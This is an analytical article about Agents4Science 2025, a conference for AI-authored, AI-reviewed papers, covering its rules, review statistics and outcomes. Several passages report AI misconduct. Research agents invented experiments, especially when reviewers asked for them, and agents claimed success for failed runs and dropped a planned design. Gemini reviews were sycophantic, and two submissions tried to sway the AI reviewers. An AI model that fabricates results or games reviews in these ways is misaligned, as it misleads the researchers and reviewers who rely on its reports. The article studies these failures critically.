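# Agents4Science 2025: the Stanford conference for AI-authored and AI-reviewed papers

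## Why the conference was held and what it required

Agents4Science 2025, in full the 1st Open Conference of AI Agents for Science, was an online conference for research papers with an AI system as first author. It took place on 22 October 2025. James Zou, an associate professor of biomedical data science at Stanford University, organised it with Owen Queen, Nitya Thakkar and Eric Sun, also of Stanford, and Federico Bianchi of Together AI, a company that rents out computing power for AI models. AI systems also wrote the first round of reviews, and human experts then read the papers with the highest scores. The organisers accepted 48 of the 315 submissions.

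The organisers also wrote the fullest account of the event. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, count more than 1,800 registrations for the free Zoom webinar. People gave the talks: human co-authors of 14 papers described their findings and what working with the AI had been like, and a panel of researchers and editors discussed where AI agents might take science. In the programme that Agents4Science (2025) published, the whole day fits between 8:45 and noon, Pacific time. Three prize-winning papers had twenty minutes each, the panel had an hour, and ten recorded talks with live discussion filled the rest. (That makes 13 papers, one short of the organisers' later count.)

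The organisers use "AI agent" to mean a system that connects a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-producing AI behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to software tools, databases and literature search to carry out tasks with many steps. Given a research question, an agent can write code, run it, read the output, try another approach and draft a paper about the result.

Computer science researchers publish much of their work at conferences. Authors submit a finished paper by a deadline, and several experts in the field, called peer reviewers, score it and write comments. The authors can usually reply (the rebuttal) before a programme committee decides which papers to accept. NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, work this way, and Agents4Science took its review guidelines from NeurIPS.

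In 2025 most journals and meetings barred AI co-authors and told reviewers not to rely on AI, according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* (2025). This was partly out of worry about hallucinations, the invented facts and references that a model presents as real. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says in *Use of AI by Authors* that a chatbot cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of a work. AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, lets reviewers use AI tools to improve their wording but not to generate the content of a review. However, AAAI had just added AI reviews to supplement the human ones, as David Powers, a computer scientist at Flinders University, points out in Scimex's *First conference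 for entirely AI-authored research papers* (2025), a collection of comments by Australian academics.

### The case for an open venue

The organisers set up the conference in response to those bans. On its home page, *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (Agents4Science, 2025), they write that AI already has a part in every stage of research, yet almost no journal or conference lets authors credit it. Researchers therefore have a reason to hide or play down what the AI did. Because nobody can study hidden use, the organisers argue, the field learns little about where AI does good scientific work and where it fails, and has no evidence on which to base better rules. They therefore created a venue where authors lost nothing by being open about their use of AI, and where AI authorship was "not only allowed but required".

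The weakest part of this argument is the claim that bans on AI authorship lead researchers to hide their use of AI. The medical editors deny AI credit as an author but let researchers use it if they disclose it. They may treat nondisclosure as misconduct, so on paper disclosing is safer than hiding. Zou's own explanation has more to do with opinion than with rules. In remarks that appear in Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*, he said that some stigma still attaches to AI and that "people are incentivized to hide or to minimize it". That seems plausible, but Bianchi and colleagues cite only one source and give no figure of their own for the statement that researchers often hide their use of AI.

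The claim that hidden AI use escapes study is easier to accept. A workshop chair at the 2026 ICLR conference told Scientific American that journals and conferences usually lack tools that reliably detect AI-generated work, so an editor has little evidence of AI use if authors don't disclose it. It is less clear how much an open venue can reveal about hidden use, since its data come from people who were willing to disclose their methods.

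The rules have not loosened much since. The same workshop chair said that the main ICLR conference does not allow purely AI-written papers. NeurIPS (2026) requires position papers to be substantially human-written and allows AI only for copy-editing and similar changes.

Zou came to the subject through his own research. In July 2025, his group and John Pak's at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub published the Virtual Lab, a system in which an AI "principal investigator" sets up specialist agents and a critic to work on a problem. Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* describes how the system designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against recent variants of the COVID-19 virus. Pak's team made the nanobodies and found that they bound tightly. Zou estimated that humans stepped in about 1% of the time. Bianchi and colleagues name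 nanobody design among the promising examples of AI as a "co-scientist", then list questions that such examples leave unanswered: how creative the agents are, how people should work with them, and how well LLMs can judge scientific work.

The organisers set three goals for the conference, under the headings of inquiry, norms and transparency. They wanted to see what AI agents can and cannot do in research, and counted "instructive failures" as useful results. They also wanted to start developing standards for attribution, verification and ethics in a setting where mistakes would do little harm. Finally, they wanted a public record of how AI takes part in research, so they required authors to disclose the AI's share of the work and promised to release those disclosures along with the AI reviewers' prompts and reviews.

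The organisers told prospective authors that they were unsure whether AI is good enough to do science and review papers. Their answer to that question began "We don't know yet". On mistakes that the AI reviewers might miss, they wrote: "We anticipate that errors will happen, and studying them will be instructive." By that standard, the conference would have been useful even if the papers were bad, because bad papers would also have been data.

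An advisory board of eleven gave the experiment some credibility, and the organisers planned to have its members assess the top-rated papers for talks and awards. Five came from Stanford: Yejin Choi (computer science), Surya Ganguli (applied physics), the Nobel laureate Guido Imbens (economics), Anshul Kundaje (genetics and computer science) and Risa Wechsler (physics). Eric Topol of Scripps Research, Haifeng Xu of the University of Chicago and Linjun Zhang of Rutgers were also members. The remaining three had experience of running the kind of journal or conference whose rules Agents4Science set aside: Barbara Cheifet, chief editor of *Nature Biotechnology*; Xiao-Li Meng, chief editor of the *Harvard Data Science Review*; and Carl Vondrick, a programme chair of ICLR in 2025.

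### The rules for authors

Authors had until 15 September 2025 to submit, and the organisers released their decisions on 5 October. The AI agent had to be the main contributor, "akin to a sole first author in a conventional paper". It had to write the code and text and make the figures. Humans could advise by offering ideas, checking outputs and giving feedback, and they could sign as co-authors if they documented their contributions. The organisers excluded work done primarily by humans and welcomed papers with no human input. Authors could use any model, commercial or open, and could also combine several agents or build their own.

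The rules were unclear about who had to come up with the research idea. In the call for papers, which the law lecturer Jonathan Harlen quotes in the Scimex collection, the organisers expected AI systems to "lead the hypothesis generation, experimentation, and writing processes". But in their answers to authors, they let human advisors offer ideas and required the AI to do the core work, which they listed as coding, figures and writing. A team that gave its agent a ready-made question could reasonably think it had followed the rules as described in those answers.

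Submissions could come from any field of science, engineering or computation. The one practical limit was that a paper could not rely substantially on wet-lab experiments by human authors, meaning work with cells, chemicals and other physical samples. The agent had to conduct most of the research, and an LLM cannot do physical lab work. Zou's own nanobody study, which included tests in Pak's laboratory, would probably have broken this rule. The exclusion pushed the conference towards research that a computer can carry out from start to finish.

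Papers went through a single round of review. The organisers left out the rebuttal stage to keep the workflow simple, so authors could not answer a mistaken reviewer or submit a revised version. They could still send the same paper to another conference or journal afterwards. All submissions and reviews went up on OpenReview, a website where conferences post papers and their reviews, and the organisers invited readers to point out any mistakes the AI had made. The prize for the top papers was computing credit.

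The conference gave developers of research agents a rare chance to get outside feedback on work that AI had done unaided. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, describe a system that takes a published paper and its code, looks for a weakness in the method and tries to improve on it. They call the conference an ideal platform for evaluating their work, and submitted three of the system's papers to get the AI reviewers' feedback. The conference rejected all three, and the team published the main criticisms and conceded that they were fair.

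### The two checklists and the A-to-D scale

Every submission had to include two completed checklists. The organisers adapted the first from NeurIPS. It has ten questions, each answered yes, no or not applicable, with a line of justification. They cover the accuracy of the paper's claims, its limitations, the assumptions behind any proofs, reproducibility, access to data and code, experimental settings, statistical significance, computing resources, ethics and social impact. A "no" did not automatically mean rejection. In the guidelines on the form, the organisers said they would not reject a paper merely for missing code, unless the code was central to the contribution, and would instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. *LECTOR* (2025), a paper about an algorithm that schedules vocabulary practice, answered no on open code and error bars.

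The second checklist was the conference's own and dealt with the AI's share of the work. Authors gave a letter to each of four stages of the research, with a written explanation:

- A: humans did at least 95% of the work
- B: humans did 50–95%
- C: AI did 50–95%
- D: AI did at least 95%

The organisers' fifth question was what limitations authors had found in using AI as a partner or lead author. Powers, who attended the conference, thought this kind of disclosure was "far more useful than an outright ban".

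Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, print the answers for their own accepted paper, "The Consistency Confound", on the failure of one method for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training).

| Stage | What the stage covers | Letter | Who did what, by the authors' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Background research, choice of topic and question | C | Humans set the initial search space; agents produced the specific hypothesis by combining existing papers |
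| Design | Planning the experiments, coding and running them | D | Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the plans, baselines and metrics; humans gave high-level approval |
| Analysis | Processing the data and interpreting the results | D | Claude Code, a coding agent, did the coding from end to end; humans supplied access tokens for a site that hosts models and datasets |
| Writing | Text, figures, layout and narrative | D | AI structured the narrative and made the figures; humans did a final check and minor copy-editing |

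The letters are the authors' own estimates, and the percentages have no unit. They could be shares of hours, lines of text or decisions, which would give different answers. Trehan and Chopra chose D for writing, but they also describe two rounds of editing with Claude Code, one for continuity and flow and one to tone down overoptimistic claims. Whether that was less than 5% of the writing depends on the unit. *LECTOR* has the same four letters, C, D, D and D. Its authors say they stepped in on the writing only for formatting and for tasks the AI had repeatedly failed at, such as deleting the instruction text from the checklists.

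*Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025), a study of how Reddit users reacted to new GPT models, includes the same form. Its letters are B, B, A and B, which would make it mostly human work, but the explanations beside them describe mostly AI work. Next to the A for analysis, the authors write that AI analysed all 22,411 Reddit comments autonomously. They limit the human part in the writing to debugging, organisational guidance and quality assurance. They probably read the scale in reverse.

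Slips like this can carry over into the conference's data. The organisers' *Paper Submissions* page lists each paper's four letters and an overall autonomy score out of 12, alongside its review scores and the result of an AI agent's code audit. The maximum of 12 would be consistent with scoring each of the four stages from 0 points for an A to 3 for a D. On that scoring, "The Consistency Confound" gets 11. *Mutual Wanting* would get 3, or 9 if its reversed scale were corrected.

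## How 315 submissions were reviewed and reduced to 48

The organisers had twenty days between the submission deadline and the announcement of decisions. They received 315 papers and desk-rejected 62 incomplete ones, meaning they turned them away without review. Three AI reviewers, running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average score of 4.0 or more went to a human expert, and the programme committee accepted 48.

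The acceptance rate was therefore 15% of all submissions, 19% of the complete ones and 61% of the shortlist. The 19% figure is the best measure of how selective the reviewing was, since nobody judged the merits of the incomplete papers. The AI stage removed 174 papers, and the committee removed another 31.

Other accounts give slightly different numbers. Science News reports 314 submissions. David Powers, in his comments for Scimex, says 254 papers went to the AI reviewers and 80 to the human ones, and Smithsonian magazine also gives 80. These differences change the rates by no more than one percentage point.

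The organisers had planned to use human reviews only for choosing talks and awards, but the reviews also counted towards acceptance. The human experts followed the same guidelines as the AI reviewers and did not see the AI reviews. The organisers weighed both kinds of review together but have not published a formula for doing so. The AI reviewers did not necessarily misjudge all 31 papers rejected at this stage, as some may have lost out to stronger papers.

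### How the organisers calibrated the AI reviewers

The AI reviewers assessed soundness, significance, clarity and originality, following the NeurIPS guidelines. Bianchi and colleagues calibrated them using anonymised papers from ICLR 2022 and 2025, along with the human reviewers' scores and the final decisions. They revised the instructions several times to make the AI scores correlate more closely with the average human score. All three models got the same prompt. Miyai and colleagues, who had three papers in the competition, write instead that the organisers gave the models sample reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025 to learn from.

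Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, regardless of how high they are. If human reviewers give three papers 2, 3 and 4, and a model gives them 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though the model's scores are all two points too high. Adjusting a prompt to improve correlation can therefore leave a model as lenient as before, which may have happened with Gemini.

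The calibration papers also came from human authors in machine learning. Bianchi and colleagues report no test of the prompt on other subjects or on AI-written papers, and they don't say what correlation they reached on the ICLR set.

### Three reviewers with different standards

The three models differed widely in how strict they were. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. On the NeurIPS scale, 2 is a reject and 4 is a borderline accept, so GPT-5's average was close to a reject and Gemini's was just above a borderline accept.

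The organisers published the individual scores behind these averages, and a set of slides called *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* (2026) analyses them. Its author explains in a blog post, *can ai replace human paper reviewers*, that Codex collected the data, ChatGPT analysed them and Claude made the slides. The slides contain some mistakes. For instance, they show the AI reviewers scoring all 315 papers, but their total of 751 AI reviews is enough for only about 250. The average scores do match the organisers' figures, so it is possible to tell which model each anonymous reviewer was. In the table, the range of scores comes from the slides and the other figures from Bianchi and colleagues.

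| AI reviewer | Average score | Range of scores | Mean absolute difference from the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 1 to 4 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1 to 5 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 1 to 6 | 2.73 |

The last column shows the average absolute difference between each model's score and the human expert's, for the 79 shortlisted papers only. GPT-5 and Claude differed from the expert by about one point on average, and Gemini by almost three.

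Gemini's figure partly reflects the selection process, because a paper usually needed a high score from Gemini to be shortlisted. The comparison therefore leaves out most of the papers Gemini scored low. GPT-5's small distance from the human scores may be partly due to the narrow range of its own scores. A reviewer who gave every paper a 3 would stay close to a human whose scores were mostly between 2 and 4, but would not help tell good papers from bad.

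The models agreed better on which papers were stronger. The average correlation between pairs of AI reviewers was 0.48, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship between two sets of scores and 0 means no linear relationship. Human reviewers may do no better. The web page *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, from the makers of an AI reviewing tool, reports a correlation of 0.41 between two human reviewers of the same ICLR 2025 papers. The comparison is rough because the 0.41 is based on rankings and the organisers' 0.48 on raw scores.

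The differences in strictness could be extreme on individual papers. According to the slides, the highest and lowest AI scores were at least three points apart for 49% of papers, and one paper got a 1 from GPT-5 and a 6 from Gemini. Stated confidence didn't help in choosing between the AI reviewers' scores, because it was 5 out of 5, the maximum, in all 751 AI reviews. Human reviewers' confidence averaged 3.5.

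Powers left the conference with the impression that Gemini had given "the vast majority of papers 6/6". Gemini's average of 4.23 rules that out. At most about 65% of papers could have received a 6, and only if all the others received a 1 (solving 6p + (1 − p) = 4.23, where p is the share of sixes). The slides also show that roughly 35% of papers were in a group that got low scores from all three models, including Gemini. If Gemini gave that group an average of 2, it gave the others about 5.4. Gemini therefore gave high scores to a large part of the field, but low scores to some papers. Powers may have been thinking of the shortlist, where sixes were probably common.

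### How the average worked as a cut-off

A paper needed an average score of 4.0 from its three AI reviewers, or 12 points in total, to go to a human expert. If Gemini gave it a 6, a 3 from each of the other two was enough, even though the NeurIPS scale calls a 3 a "borderline reject".

A 1 or 2 from Gemini was also enough to keep a paper out, because GPT-5 never gave more than 4 and Claude never more than 5, so the total could not reach 12. A paper with a 1 from GPT-5 could still get through with a 5 from Claude and a 6 from Gemini.

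*Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* goes further and overstates the problem by calling the three-model committee an illusion. Its evidence is that the average score had a 90% correlation with Gemini's score alone, but any average correlates with the scores that go into it. If three reviewers' scores were equally spread out and correlated at 0.48 with one another, the average would correlate with each reviewer's scores at about 0.81. Gemini's correlation was higher, at 0.90, so it had more than a third of the influence, but the other two models still affected the average.

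Gemini's influence on the ranking came from the wider spread of its scores. The explanation in the slides is that its scores were higher, but adding one point to every Gemini score would put more papers above 4.0 without changing their order. The remedy in the slides, converting each model's scores to a common scale such as percentiles before averaging them, would still work.

### The 174 papers that no human reviewed

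Human experts scored only papers that the AI reviewers had already rated highly. Their scores can therefore be used to identify weak papers that the AI reviewers overrated, but not to estimate how many good papers were among the 174 below the cutoff.

We can't tell from the published scores whether all 174 low-scoring papers deserved rejection or whether a few dozen were as good as the 48 that got in. To find out, the organisers would have had to send some of the 174 to human experts too, without saying which papers had scored low. Even 30 picked at random would have given a rough estimate. Somebody could still do this, since the papers and reviews are public.

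One of the public reviews suggests that some individual scores were wrongful rejections. Gemini gave a 1 to a submission that cited a model called "GPT-5-2025-08-07", and its review described the citation as fictional. OpenAI had released that version of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five weeks before the submission deadline and presumably after Gemini's training data ended. *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* nevertheless presents the review as a success for AI fact-checking. The submission may have had other faults, but with a 1 from Gemini it could not make the shortlist, and there was no rebuttal stage in which to correct the mistake.

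### What the reviews caught and what they missed

The AI reviewers were best at finding contradictions within a paper. In one medical submission, all three noticed that the abstract did not match the content. One review listed conflicting claims about whether SV2A or GRIN2A was the best gene marker for predicting the course of a disease, and impossible numbers in the figure captions. A careful human reader could find the same problems, but would have to check every number in the text against every table and caption, which reviewers with little time often don't do.

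The AI reviewers were less dependable as judges of merit. Bianchi and colleagues found examples of sycophancy, a model's tendency to praise or agree more than the material deserves, especially in Gemini's reviews. Gemini described a paper on generating human-like text as "technically flawless, rigorously evaluated, and highly impactful". The human reviewer of the same paper thought the evaluation was incomplete, and complained that the paper didn't present its study of the literature in detail or fully analyse all three of its datasets. The reviewer suspected that either the experiments were unfinished or "only the positive results were cherry-picked for presentation".

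Reviewers also cannot find some errors by reading the paper alone. Miyai and colleagues point out that AI reviewers cannot compare a paper's text with the results of its experiments. The reviews of their three submissions generally praised the comprehensive ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes. When the team later checked newer versions of the papers against the code and results, they found descriptions of additional experiments that their system had never run.

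Feedback from an AI reviewer could make this worse. While developing the system, the team found that when an AI reviewer asked for more ablation studies, the writing agent often invented them, and the paper's score went up. A human reviewer who had only the text could have been fooled in the same way.

### Automated checks on references and code

The organisers therefore added checks that did not depend on a reviewer's judgement. The most extensive check was of references. A program extracted the title and other details of every reference in every submission and searched the web for a match. If it found none, it flagged the reference as a possible hallucination, and the organisers posted a notice on the paper's OpenReview page with a sample of the flagged references.

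The program flagged no references in 111 papers, about 44% of the complete submissions, and at least one in each of the other 142. Bianchi and colleagues describe the 44% as papers with no hallucinated references, which the method cannot establish. A flag means that the search found no match, either because the reference is invented or because it is a real work that has a garbled title or is hard to find online. The organisers give no error rate for the program, so the number of papers with invented references could be well below 142.

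The check can also miss problems, because a real work may be unrelated to the sentence that cites it. Miyai and colleagues prevented their system from citing non-existent papers, but it still cited real ones in irrelevant places. They attributed this to the agent working from abstracts instead of full papers.

Powers noticed in the organisers' slides that papers with fewer references also had a smaller share of references that the program could verify. He called this "a kind of double jeopardy", meaning that authors who were bad at referencing fell short in both quantity and quality.

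Agents4Science lists the results of the code audits with each paper's scores. In principle, the audits partly close the gap that Miyai and colleagues describe, because an agent with the code can check whether an experiment in the text exists. Bianchi and colleagues do not discuss the audits in their account, so it is unclear how many papers failed or whether a failure counted against them. Another automated check found two attempts to influence the AI reviewers, and the organisers accepted neither paper.

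### The critics of AI reviewing

James Evans, a computational social scientist at the University of Chicago, was one of several academics who had doubts about the AI reviewers. He thinks many LLMs are too agreeable to produce the conflict and diversity of views that pathbreaking work needs, Smithsonian magazine reports. Gemini's reviews were too agreeable, but GPT-5 never gave any paper more than a 4. Excessive praise was more a fault of one model than of AI reviewing in general, and the organisers could have reduced it by choosing or weighting their reviewers differently.

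Andrew Lensen, who directs the artificial intelligence programme at Victoria University of Wellington, looked at some of the accepted papers for the Science Media Centre's *First-ever research conference led by AI*. He noted that the AI reviewers often disagreed, but that human reviewers often do too, and the correlations of 0.48 and 0.41 suggest he was right. He was more worried that a review can look good and still miss the most important criticisms, because developers build LLMs to give good-looking answers. Gemini's verdict on the text-generation paper is a clear example.

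Karin Verspoor, dean of computing technologies at RMIT University in Melbourne, made a more basic objection in the Scimex collection. She argued that science is supposed to advance knowledge, but these models are unreliable at the edge of what we know because their training rests on statistical patterns. Armin Chitizadeh, who researches AI ethics at the University of Sydney, feared before the event that AI reviewers would miss real innovation and undervalue unconventional writing, which would disadvantage minority groups. After attending, he said they had often overlooked core ideas in favour of surface features. The conference data can't show whether the AI reviewers missed original work, because any such paper would be among the 174 that no human expert read.

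A later study gives Verspoor and Chitizadeh some support. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that, among papers from two 2024 finance meetings, a rise of one standard deviation in GPT-4o's score went with a 44% higher chance of publication in one of the top three finance journals within two years. The model's judgements of correctness and exposition helped predict publication, but its judgements of originality and significance did not. This matches the pattern at Agents4Science, where the reviewers were good at finding inconsistencies and poor at judging merit, though GPT-4o is older than any of the conference's three reviewers and newer models may do better.

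Models also still differ widely. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four LLMs review 200 articles that had just appeared in journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The strictest model recommended major revision or rejection for every article, and the most lenient did so for 17.5%. Harsh reviews of published articles can be justified, since good journals do publish flawed work. Hamroun's other test gives clearer evidence. He planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each manuscript, and the models' detection rates ranged from 17% to 60.5%.

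Chitizadeh also thought that several AI systems together generally did better than one. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found much the same after planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93, though Litvak did not count false alarms. But this benefit comes from pooling the criticisms, and Agents4Science averaged the scores. If only GPT-5 finds a fatal error and gives the paper a 2, a pooled list still includes the error. With averaging, a 4 from Claude and a 6 from Gemini raise the score to 4.0, and the paper goes through to the next round.

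*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in favour of AI reviewing. It compares reviews by Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model, with 134 reviews that well-paid human experts wrote of 124 draft papers. The AI reviews were rated higher on every criterion and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Another AI model did most of the judging, but former journal editors who judged a sample blind also preferred the AI reviews. If this result holds up, Lensen's worry about good-looking but inaccurate reviews applies less to current models than to those of 2025. However, the reviews in this study advised authors on improving drafts and did not decide whether papers were accepted.

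## What the papers contained and how good they were

Most of the papers were about AI. Bianchi and colleagues used LLMs to sort the 253 complete submissions by subject, and put 64.3% in AI and machine learning. The most common themes were applications of AI to science and the evaluation of AI models. Mathematics (15 papers) and physics (10) were the next largest subjects, followed by biology, medicine, astronomy, economics and other fields. Among accepted papers, the share in AI and machine learning was slightly higher, at 69.6%.

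*Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counted the 247 papers on the conference's public list by subject and decision. The conference accepted 32 of the 154 papers on AI and machine learning and three of the five in economics, but none of the ten in medicine or the nine in physics. At the overall acceptance rate, it would have accepted three or four of those 19.

The human co-authors came from 28 countries, led by the United States (40.5%), China (17.5%) and Japan (5.9%). Of those who gave an affiliation, 79% worked in academia and 15% in industry. OpenAI's GPT models appeared in 62.5% of the 48 accepted papers, and Gemini and Claude each appeared in a third. Only eight papers used a specialised research agent, so the conference mostly tested the general-purpose commercial models of mid-2025.

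### How much of the work the AI did

Authors reported that AI did a larger share of the work in later stages. According to the organisers' slides, as described by David Powers in comments for Scimex, AI did at least 95% of the hypothesis development in less than a third of submissions. It did at least 95% of the data analysis in almost half of submissions, and at least 95% of the writing in more than half. Armin Chitizadeh, who also attended, noticed that the early conceptual stages "relied heavily on human input".

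Authors reported that 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers were fully AI-driven, meaning that AI did at least 95% of the work at all four stages. Bianchi and colleagues infer that "higher-quality work tended to include greater human involvement". This inference can be tested by converting their percentages into approximate counts. The percentages for accepted papers fit a total of 47 better than 48, so they probably omit one paper.

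| AI's share, by the authors' account | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% of every stage | 59 | 7 | 12% |
| More than half of every stage, but under 95% of at least one | 84 | 19 | 23% |
| Less than half of at least one stage | 110 | 21 | 19% |

The fully AI-driven papers had the lowest acceptance rate. Papers where humans did most of the work in at least one stage were accepted no more often than those where AI did most of the work in every stage with some human help.

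The low acceptance rate for fully AI-driven papers could also be due to chance. If the AI's share of the work had no effect on acceptance, about 11 of the 59 papers would be accepted on average, and seven or fewer would be accepted about 8% of the time. Including equally unlikely results in the other direction raises the probability to about 13%, well above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

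The count of seven is uncertain. *The Denario project* (2025), which describes a system of AI research agents, reports that the conference accepted only five fully AI-generated papers, including one by Denario on cosmology. With five acceptances out of 59, the probability of getting the result by chance falls to about 2%, so the organisers' inference depends on how two papers are classified.

Even a real difference would not prove that human help made the papers better, because people who put more time into a project may also choose better projects or hold back the failures. The four stages do not cover this kind of selection. For example, when Miyai and colleagues evaluated Jr. AI Scientist, a later version of their system, one of them read six generated papers for each starting paper and picked the best.

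The letters are also self-reported. Andrew Lensen told the Science Media Centre that some accepted papers reported using AI only to help with experimental design and to check grammar. He called this "a bit disingenuous", since the rules required the AI to be the main contributor, and he worried that it would make AI agents look more impressive than they are. Other papers, such as *Mutual Wanting*, may have used the scale backwards. Random mistakes like this tend to hide differences between groups, so the true gap could be larger than the table suggests.

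### How four projects went

"Simulating Two-Sided Job Marketplaces with AI Agents" won one of the three best-paper awards. It uses LLMs as the clients and freelancers in a simulated job market, and studies how differences between the models affect the balance between efficiency and fairness. Silvia Terragni, a machine-learning engineer at Upwork, told Science News that she described the kinds of problems her company deals with to ChatGPT and asked it for paper ideas, and that "one of these was the winner". She concluded that AI can come up with novel ideas.

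Powers, who thought the paper was excellent, says two AI systems played a large part in every stage. The team still supplied the context and picked the idea from a list. Powers reports the systems sped up the work and contributed knowledge of economics that the computer scientists lacked. They also tended to lose focus and wrote code that the team found hard to modify.

Min Min Fong and Abhishek Nagaraj won another award for a study of towing fees in San Francisco. The city cut the fees sharply for people on low incomes in August 2020, and they found that this helped people get their cars back. Agents4Science lists the method as difference-in-differences, which compares how an outcome changed after a policy for people it affected and people it didn't. The comparison depends on the policy's start date, but the AI kept getting that date wrong, and Fong discovered the error only by checking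 the original source. A reviewer with only the paper could easily have missed it. Fong valued the AI's help with computation but concluded that "the core scientific work still remains human-driven".

The third prize-winner, "BadScientist", examined whether AI-written papers with unsound results can fool AI reviewers.

"The Consistency Confound" shows how much failed work can precede an accepted paper. Trehan and Chopra built a pipeline of six agents, each handling one stage, such as generating ideas or planning experiments, and used Claude Code to run the experiments and write up the results. They started with more than 135 published papers and narrowed the resulting ideas to four after asking the source papers' authors for advice. Three of the four projects failed while the agents were running or evaluating the experiments.

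The fourth paper tested whether a method for detecting hallucinations could also detect jailbreaks, and found that it could not reliably. The AI reviewers gave it 4, 6 and 4, and the human reviewer gave it a 4, a borderline accept. The AI reviewer that gave a 6 found no significant weaknesses. The human thought the evaluation was careful, but criticized the paper for its limited scope, its simple baselines and for not attempting a better method. The paper passed the conference's code audit.

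Trehan and Chopra describe six ways in which their agents failed:

- **Old habits from training data.** The agents used outdated software libraries and standard data formats even when told to use something else.
- **Drift from the plan.** In one project, training ran into time limits after 1% of the steps, and the coding agent replaced the proposed design with a simpler standard one. The experiment then no longer tested the original idea.
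- **Lost context.** In long projects, the agents forgot earlier settings and decisions. One draft read like a list of experiments because the agent had not gone back to the original idea.
- **Overexcitement.** The agents reported success when experiments had clearly failed, and described ordinary results as "seminal contributions".
- **Too little domain knowledge.** The agents went ahead with a comparison even though the baseline method was performing 95% below its established level, which made the result meaningless.
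- **Poor scientific taste.** They ran one experiment with a single random seed, so they could not tell a real effect from luck.

Even the successful project's experiments produced degenerate output, and no agent flagged it until a human stepped in. Trehan and Chopra still rated the analysis D, meaning at least 95% AI. The human contribution may well have been that small by their measure, but without it the paper might have reported a meaningless result. Four projects, each run once, are too few to show how common these failures are.

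The three Jr. AI Scientist papers had less human help and did worse. The reviewers' main criticisms were that the methods barely improved on the originals and were not compared with any others, the ideas were incremental, and the theoretical explanations were shallow. Miyai and colleagues agreed. Their system edits code until the score goes up, so it can find an improvement without explaining why it works, and some of its successes may be luck.

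They also argue that rejection doesn't prove the system is weak, because most accepted papers had human help. That is fair, since at a 12% acceptance rate for fully AI-driven papers, a team that submitted three would have all three rejected about two-thirds of the time.

The invented experiments in the system's later papers were a more serious problem. They appeared in papers from two of the three projects, although the system's instructions prohibited them. They were in the ablations and extra analyses, which readers are less likely to check closely than the main results.

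Another error during development produced a false improvement. The task was to distinguish images of known classes from images of unknown ones. The standard test code processes the two kinds in separate batches, and the agent's method adjusted each image's score using the other images in its batch. Because each batch contained only one kind of image, the adjustment leaked information about the correct answer into the scores. The team writes that a human expert would recognise this mistake immediately.

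A separate AI reviewer scored some of the team's discarded papers higher than the one the team kept, even though those papers contained more hallucinated numbers and claims.

### What reviewers and authors thought

Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist on the advisory board, was the harshest critic from inside the conference. She told Science News that the papers she reviewed were technically correct, "but they were neither interesting nor important". She doubted that today's agents could design robust scientific questions, and warned that their technical skill can "mask poor scientific judgment".

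An economics professor who reviewed the job-marketplace paper was much more positive, calling it "a really interesting paper in a fast-developing area" with well-supported results. The two verdicts are compatible because the economist was judging a single paper, which later won a prize, while Wechsler was describing a group of papers.

Many authors shared Wechsler's doubts about the AI's ideas. In the answers that Bianchi and colleagues collected, some wrote that the AI could not get beyond the experimental templates they had given it, or that its ideas lacked "deep domain expertise and nuanced interpretation". Others complained that it presented weak evidence as an important finding, wrote faulty code and invented references. These complaints are somewhat credible because they come from people who chose to submit AI-led work and had little reason to criticize it unfairly.

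### Comparing the submissions with human papers

Oh and colleagues tried to measure the difference between AI and human papers. They define "scientific slop" as a breakdown in the reasoning that connects the parts of a paper, even when each part looks plausible alone. Their score combines six signs:

- tables, figures and sections that no other section refers to
- sentences that repeat earlier sections
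- claims that come before the context supporting them
- citations that are not related to any other work
- method diagrams cluttered with results or commentary
- results without a single concrete example

Researchers paired 390 AI-generated papers with human-written papers on similar topics. The AI paper had the higher slop score in 85.9% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Binoculars, a tool that looks for AI-generated text by its wording, identified the AI paper in 68.7% of the pairs.

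These figures combine the 247 Agents4Science papers with 143 from FARS, a fully automated research system, and Oh and colleagues give no separate accuracy for the conference. It must be at least about 78%, though. The score was right for about 335 pairs in total, and even if those included all 143 FARS pairs, the remaining 192 or so came from Agents4Science.

This still doesn't show that AI authorship caused the difference, because all the human papers had been accepted at leading venues, while Agents4Science had rejected 199 of the 247 AI papers. Oh and colleagues found that their score also separates rejected from accepted human submissions to ICLR in every year from 2017 to 2025, so part of the gap probably reflects the difference between rejected and accepted work. Comparing only the 48 accepted AI papers with their human counterparts would be fairer, but Oh and colleagues do not report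 that result.

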